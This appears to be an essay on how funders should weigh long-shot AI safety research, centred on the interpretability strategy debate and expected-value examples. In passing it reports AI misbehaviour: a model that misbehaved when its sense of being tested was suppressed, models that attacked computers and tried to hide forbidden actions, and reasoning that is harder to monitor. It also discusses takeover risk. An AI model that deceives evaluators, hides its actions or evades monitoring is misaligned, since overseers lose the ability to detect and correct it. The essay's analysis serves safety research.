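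Less tested ideas need a larger correction, so the ranking can change. A 20% estimate that deserves 80% of the weight falls to about 15%, and overtakes a 30% estimate that deserves only half. The correction will often count against the most novel work, where estimates are noisiest. But it doesn't always change the decision. If B's 10% came from a field with a 5% average, weighting the estimate and the average equally lowers it to about 7%, which is still enough to put B before A when there is time for both.

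A funder should avoid making this correction twice. An expert who started from the field average and adjusted for the project's details has already made part of it, and so has an organiser who corrected her answer using a reference class.

### Paying to find out early

A funder can also pay for a pilot before deciding whether to fund a full project. Suppose the full project costs $10 million, success would be worth $80 million, and the chance of success is 10%. Funding it outright loses $2 million on average. Suppose also that a $1 million pilot would give encouraging results in 90% of cases where the full project would succeed and in 20% of cases where it would fail. If the results are encouraging, the chance of success rises to one in three. Running the pilot, and continuing only if the results are encouraging, gains $3.5 million on average after all costs.

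The project needs at least a 12.5% chance of success to be worth funding without a pilot, but a 4.6% chance is enough to justify running a pilot first. Above about 47%, the funder should skip the pilot and pay for the whole project. The pilot is only worth running if it is informative. If 70% of projects that would fail also produced encouraging pilot results, running the pilot would lose $1 million on average when the chance of success is 10%.

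A better estimate of the chance of early success is useful only if it could change whether the funder pays for the pilot. The pilot is worth funding at either 10% or 40%, so the funder has no reason to spend another month interviewing experts to settle which is right. A disagreement between 3% and 10% is worth resolving, because the pilot is worth funding at 10% but not at 3%.

An optimistic estimate should also make no difference if another funder would pay for the same work anyway, or if even an early success would come too late to use. A long pilot can cause that delay. In the example, the pilot is still worthwhile if waiting cuts the value of success by up to about half, but a two-year pilot before a three-year deadline could easily cut it by more.

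Very small probabilities need separate treatment. Suppose a $5 million project has a 0.1% chance of a result worth $6 billion. Its reservation value is $1 billion, so Weitzman's rule puts it ahead of A and B. If the true chance is 0.05%, the project loses $2 million on average and the funder should never fund it. It would take a track record of more than ten thousand independent forecasts to tell those two probabilities apart. An expert's estimate of 0.1% is therefore not enough reason to fund the project, although it may justify a cheap experiment that could change the estimate substantially.

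DARPA, the US defence research agency, and venture capital investors commonly fund projects in stages. Franzoni and Veugelers think staging works best for projects that can start small and have quick tests or clear milestones, and that it is rare in the natural sciences because much of the research needs expensive equipment. Many interpretability experiments fit these conditions, and a milestone ladder can supply the stages. Tests on frontier-scale models fit less well, because access to the models may be the main obstacle from the start.

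The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme makes small bets of this kind, giving €50,000–175,000 for up to two years. A jury selects the proposals that deserve funding, and a lottery chooses among them. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports on an evaluation that found a significantly wider spread of citations than in the fund's ordinary grants. About a quarter of the recipients said their projects had failed to meet the original objectives, which is a low rate for supposed long shots. Either most of the projects were safer than the applicants believed, or the objectives were easy to meet in some form.

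### Do funders take too little risk?

Many scientists think funders avoid long shots. Franzoni and Veugelers review studies of several agencies and find that novel proposals are usually at a disadvantage. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, where the average success rate was 21.4%, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than others with the same review scores. The penalty appeared after panel discussions, not in the individual reviews.

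The scoring system may cause some of this. If reviewers give each proposal a single score for impact, a small chance of a breakthrough can get the same score as a large chance of a minor advance. Projects A and B would be hard to tell apart, and nobody could calculate a reservation value for either. An easy improvement is to ask reviewers separately how valuable success would be and how likely it is. Some funders are also trying "golden tickets", which let each panel member fund one proposal without the others' agreement. Simulations suggest that this helps novel work, but evidence from real programmes is still lacking.

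*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), the largest study of risk, covers 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. It compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on four measures, such as how far the researchers had moved from their earlier work. The riskiest grants were 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points less likely to be renewed. More novel grants were renewed more often, so a funder can favor new topics and still penalize risk.

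A penalty on risk may be justified, since many risky proposals have no real chance of a breakthrough. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some scepticism would be reasonable if researchers are overconfident about their own projects. But they suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often. This comparison leaves out the risky grants that the NIH didn't renew, which may have been worse. Franzoni and Veugelers describe research on chemical relationships in which bold departures from existing knowledge were more likely to have a high impact, but failed so often that safer work probably rewarded researchers more.

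The best-known evidence for patient funding is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009). It compares biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. HHMI appoints people for five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. NIH grants usually last three to five years and pay for specified projects. HHMI support raised the number of papers by an estimated 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. It also produced 35% more flops, papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

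HHMI scientists had more hits and more flops, as one would expect if they took bigger risks. But HHMI did not choose them at random, and its committees may have picked people who were about to try something bold anyway. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore doesn't show which part of the HHMI package mattered.

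A survey experiment suggests that longer grants alone do little. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked US professors how they would change their research if given hypothetical grants of random size and length. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Realistic changes of 15–30% in a grant's size or length changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design mainly affects who applies. The two studies can both be right, because the professors' answers were hypothetical and the experiment did not vary HHMI's other features, such as feedback and tolerance of early failure.

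For AI safety, this evidence supports looking for researchers who already want to attempt something difficult more than it supports lengthening everyone's grants. It is also evidence about papers and citations, and a highly cited interpretability paper may not make a model safer. HHMI scientists' output began to pull ahead only four or five years after appointment. On that timetable, a similar grant made today would start to show benefits in 2030 or 2031, at least a year after the example question resolves.

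## How beliefs about success have shaped real research programmes

Researchers may abandon an ambitious project because they no longer expect it to work, because they have less time, because success now seems less valuable, or because they could do more good elsewhere. Outsiders tend to assume the first reason. A funder who mistakes one reason for another will misjudge the project's chances. Interpretability is the best case for telling these reasons apart, because researchers on several sides have explained their decisions in detail.

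### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal of reaching "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted a tool that, like an MRI scan, would look inside a model and reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He had become convinced this was realistic because researchers had recently begun to trace "circuits", groups of internal features that carry out the steps of a model's reasoning.

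Amodei also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching roughly this standard within 5–10 years, or by 2030–2035. The 2027 goal was therefore much earlier than the dates he was confident about. If "bet strongly" meant an 80% chance within ten years, and the chance was the same every year, success by the end of 2027 was about 35% likely, or less if he expected most of the progress to come later. The date seems to reflect when the tool would be needed, since he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anyone collecting forecasts should record the date as a target.

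Amodei used similar reasoning to support export controls on chips. He argued that a one- or two-year lead over China could decide whether the scan works before AI becomes transformative. This argument's strength depends on how likely the scan is to start working during that extra time. The lead is very valuable if the chance is 30%, but much less so if it is 2%.

The goal looks out of reach by December 2026, given that auditors succeeded 12% of the time in one test using the tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. Missing it would be weak evidence about Amodei's judgement, because a goal with a 35% chance of being met on time is usually missed.

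Anthropic has met a different research goal early. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) as well as hundreds of outside participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October. But Anthropic already had a technical path in mind, and it judged the result itself. It had also expressed only "moderate confidence", which is too vague to score against the outcome.

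### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Soon after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, though he had once believed it might be the only method that could. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can output whatever its developers want to hear, but its internal workings would be much harder to fake. Nanda replied that interpretability tools also make errors, and that failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't prove there isn't one.

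Nanda's standard was very demanding, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he thought no other method was on course to meet it either. Amodei's goal was to detect "most" problems, so both men could be right. Nanda also left one route to success out of his forecast. He thought large numbers of AIs doing research might well exist before superintelligence does, but said he couldn't predict what they would achieve. A survey that recorded him only as a pessimist would miss this possible route to success.

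One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood, leaving out any deceptive mechanism in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations typically covered about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they tried to explain. Nanda thought the first commenter's idea could help if it were feasible, but doubted that it was.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained why their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a "proxy task" that tests progress on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. When they explore more freely, they aim to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is working.

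Part of the reason was the team's disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, the method Casper had made predictions about. The team spent much of 2024 on the method and at first learned little about whether it would ever make a model fully readable. It learned more by making predictions that could fail. For example, the researchers expected detectors built from the method's features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly didn't.

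A success at Anthropic supported the same conclusion. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misalignment, but the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this with a simple technique, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda called this an influential example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, although the written account says the team based its conclusions on many projects.

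The failed predictions lowered the team's estimate of what one method could do. The team's other reasons have little to do with the chance of success. The researchers think that AGI can go well without near-complete reverse engineering, that it may arrive fairly soon, and that their skills suit safety problems few other people are working on. They also say more ambitious goals might still work with enough time and investment.

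A shorter timeline can justify such a move even if nobody has changed their mind about the science. Suppose a team gives full reverse engineering a 10% chance of success within 15 years, with the same chance each year. If the team comes to expect dangerous AI in 5 years instead of 15, the chance of success in time falls to about 3.5%.

Nanda and colleagues also concede that undirected basic science may have a greater chance of producing an exceptional result. They want some of the field to keep doing it, but think it already attracts too many people. The team's move away from it is therefore evidence of where the team thinks one more researcher would help most, but only weak evidence about the chance of a breakthrough.

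### The defence of full understanding

A commenter on the DeepMind post thought that this kind of planning prevents breakthroughs, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. He complained that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements. Nanda agreed. He expects nothing to "solve" alignment but thinks such improvements can greatly reduce the risk. The examples of Newton and Darwin are also selective, because a fair comparison would include all the curious people who followed their interests and found nothing.

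Within a week, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of the ambitious programme. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which shows a programmer what software is doing at each step. Without one, a programmer has to guess from a few printed messages. Gao adds that developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

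Gao's evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team uses new models that it trains to be easy to interpret, so the comparison with existing models is imperfect. Gao also reports that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

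Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, and gives no probability. He bases his case on the size of the payoff, which depends on what dangerous AI will look like. He expects AGI to be very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will carry over. Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's. A researcher could switch sides by changing their mind only about how similar dangerous AI will be to current models.

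A sceptical commenter on Gao's post argued that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that researchers who settle for a good approximation are in effect doing pragmatic work. The commenter still wanted the field to include ambitious projects, because they might produce new abilities and remain useful as AI changes. A supporter argued that simpler methods are limited, because developers who correct a model whenever a warning sign appears may teach it to hide the sign. This supporter thought full understanding could plausibly arrive in time if AI did much of the work, and that a "promising" project is one that could produce results after ten years of effort.

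### What the results of 2026 add

In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the most encouraging claim for the ambitious side. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the original example of this packing in 2019, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that he now thinks they misread it.

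In 2023, an OpenAI project he started counted about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, suggest that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He also retrained an image model with a better architecture and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

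Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". The tools and criteria have also changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% overstates the progress. Most importantly, predicting what the whole network will do takes more than knowing what each neuron responds to. Paul Christiano wants explanations complete enough to predict a network's behaviour, and he doubts that any current approach can fully explain the models in AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each.

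If Cammarata is right, though, excessive pessimism led researchers to spend years building tools to untangle networks that were not tangled. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

Anthropic's interpretability team joined the pragmatic side on 3 December. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved away from its long-term attempt to understand networks fully. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6–18 months, and on new ways to describe how models think.

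Some of Lindsey's reasons concern recent model behaviour. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to find out why. Models also reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one of the easier alternatives that Nanda favoured in 2025 and makes any method of examining a model's internals more valuable.

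These developments make near-term tools more useful, but they don't make full understanding less likely. Because two of the largest teams now put less effort into full understanding, an additional researcher working on it may be more valuable than before.

Partial tools have kept improving. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model uses midway through its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers also continue to develop sparse autoencoders, which Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call a valuable tool, also in *Circuits Updates*. Both reports are preliminary. But the best tool in AuditBench didn't look inside the model at all, which supports the DeepMind team's advice to try simple methods first.

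Overall, the results of 2026 support the pragmatic side's view of what is useful now. Full understanding also looks somewhat more likely, mainly because of Cammarata's audits, but nobody has yet shown that understanding neurons leads to understanding a large network.

### A bet with a 10% chance

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) makes an unusually explicit public case for working on research that is unlikely to succeed, explaining why he went back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC hopes to explain automatically why a network behaves as it does in training, predict from the explanation how it will behave elsewhere, and then train it to behave better. This plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that every regular behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder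 than training the network.

He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He estimates that the organisation's work over the next few years will cut takeover risk by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He doesn't show every step, but hypothetical numbers can reproduce the estimate. If success would halve the risk, and ARC's work now raises the chance of success by four percentage points, the risk falls by 2% of its level (0.04 × 0.5). Crediting that work with the full 10% would give a 5% reduction, so the estimate depends on how likely success would be without it.

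Christiano also sees only a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, yet he is still working on a replacement. His estimate is compatible with Patel's summary that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, because several methods together may do better than any one, and superintelligence is probably harder to control than earlier AI.

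A commenter objected that current methods already fail to align current models, so they can hardly "scale" to better ones. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He added that developers could still lose control by applying workable methods badly, and that this possibility is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

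Garriga-Alonso, who also thinks current methods will probably be enough, made the opposite choice and left speculative alignment work. He knew the case for ambitious research, since Gao thanks him for comments on a draft. Both decisions can be reasonable, because two people who say current methods will "probably" work could put the chance of failure at 5% and 25%. If the value of a replacement is proportional to that chance, it is five times as high for the second person.

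| Decision | Chance of success | Payoff | Time | Comparative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei expands interpretability | Recent results make it realistic | A general check for hidden problems | Powerful AI could come in 2026 or 2027 | Anthropic hopes to benefit commercially |
| Nanda's team leaves full reverse engineering | Far off, but possible | Partial understanding may be enough | AGI may come fairly soon | The team's skills suit neglected problems |
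| Gao defends full understanding | Progress is real, but it may be impossible | Knowledge that carries over to new kinds of AI | No estimate | Not part of his case |
| Christiano returns to ARC | About 10% | A large cut in takeover risk | Failure may be clear in 6–12 months | He thinks others undervalue this work |

Gao and Nanda's team describe the chance of success in similar terms, but disagree more about the value of success. Nanda's team would probably not reverse its decision if it learned that full understanding is slightly more likely than it thought, but it might if it saw evidence that partial understanding will fail on later models.

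### Company plans for different levels of difficulty

Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views includes three plans, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment is easy, the company would concentrate on preventing misuse and other harms, and on speeding up AI's benefits. If it is of intermediate difficulty, Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and encourage others to adopt them. If it is close to impossible, the company would gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent a disaster, and warn governments and others so that they could stop dangerous development. According to the statement, Anthropic should assume it may be in the last case until it has good evidence otherwise.

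This plan doesn't depend on a single guess about difficulty, but it gives no probabilities, so two executives could both endorse it while one spends nearly everything on easy scenarios and the other on hard ones. Staff do argue about the odds. Hubinger first wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that the company looks great if its methods can solve the problems, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond what those methods can solve.

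In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies. The company dissolved the team after ten months, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power.

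The team's end shows that a forecast of success has to include the chance that an organisation keeps supporting the work. If a team has an 80% chance of surviving each year, it has a 41% chance of surviving four years. A four-year plan that has a 20% chance of working if completed then has about an 8% chance overall.

Patel's summary shows that people still hope to leave the research to AI systems, although the team no longer exists. Such systems may not arrive by the original deadline of mid-2027. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, which could mean early 2028. He also thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

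### Where experts would put resources

In the February 2026 survey that collected AI safety leaders' risk estimates, only 15% of respondents put technical safety research among their top three priority fields. The other 85% may have left it out for reasons other than expecting it to fail. They may think the field already has more money than it can use well, that the danger of people seizing power with AI is more urgent, or that their own contacts in government make policy work a better use of their time. A respondent could give interpretability a 30% chance of a breakthrough and still leave technical research out of their top three.

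In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy surveyed specialists and ranked research areas within technical safety. It didn't ask for probability distributions either, so its ranking, like AE Studio's ratings, doesn't separate dependable small gains from long shots. A funder looking for long shots would have to survey the specialists again.

Two more questions could have made both surveys more informative: how likely is a major success in this field by 2030, and how much would another $10 million raise that chance? A funder needs the answer to the second question, and the estimated increase could be large even for a field that few respondents put in their top three.

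### When hope becomes an excuse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that planning around hopeful cases becomes an excuse to keep building AI. A company that expects alignment to be hard can always point to the chance that it will be easy. Each hopeful assumption a plan needs also lowers the chance that the plan will apply. Suppose a plan works only if dangerous AI resembles today's models, gives clear warning signs, and appears at a company that will stop when it notices them. If each assumption has an independent 40% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 6.4%.

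The usual reply is that effort should go where it can still change the outcome. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is so easy that her work is unnecessary, a 30% chance that it is hopeless, and a 20% chance that her field could raise the probability of survival from 40% to 60%. All of the field's expected benefit, four percentage points (0.2 × 0.2), comes from the last case, so she should plan for it even though she thinks it is unlikely.

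This reply is a good defence of the researcher's plan, but not of building the AI. A 10% chance that ARC succeeds may be an excellent reason to fund ARC, but it doesn't justify building a system that will be safe only if ARC succeeds, because that system would have a 90% chance of being unsafe. Christiano accepts both points. He is working on the research despite the low odds, and Patel reports that he also wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is therefore much stronger against developers than against people who only do safety research.

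This criticism still partly applies to researchers, who can spend years on a hopeful idea that isn't working. The best protection is to write down a condition for stopping in advance. Nanda's team recommends that researchers who have found no proxy task by the end of an exploration period extend it only once, for a fixed time. Christiano is prepared to give up on any method whose costs grow faster with a model's size than the cost of training the model. Anthropic's 2023 plan has no comparable condition, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would convince the company that it was in the hardest case and should warn others.
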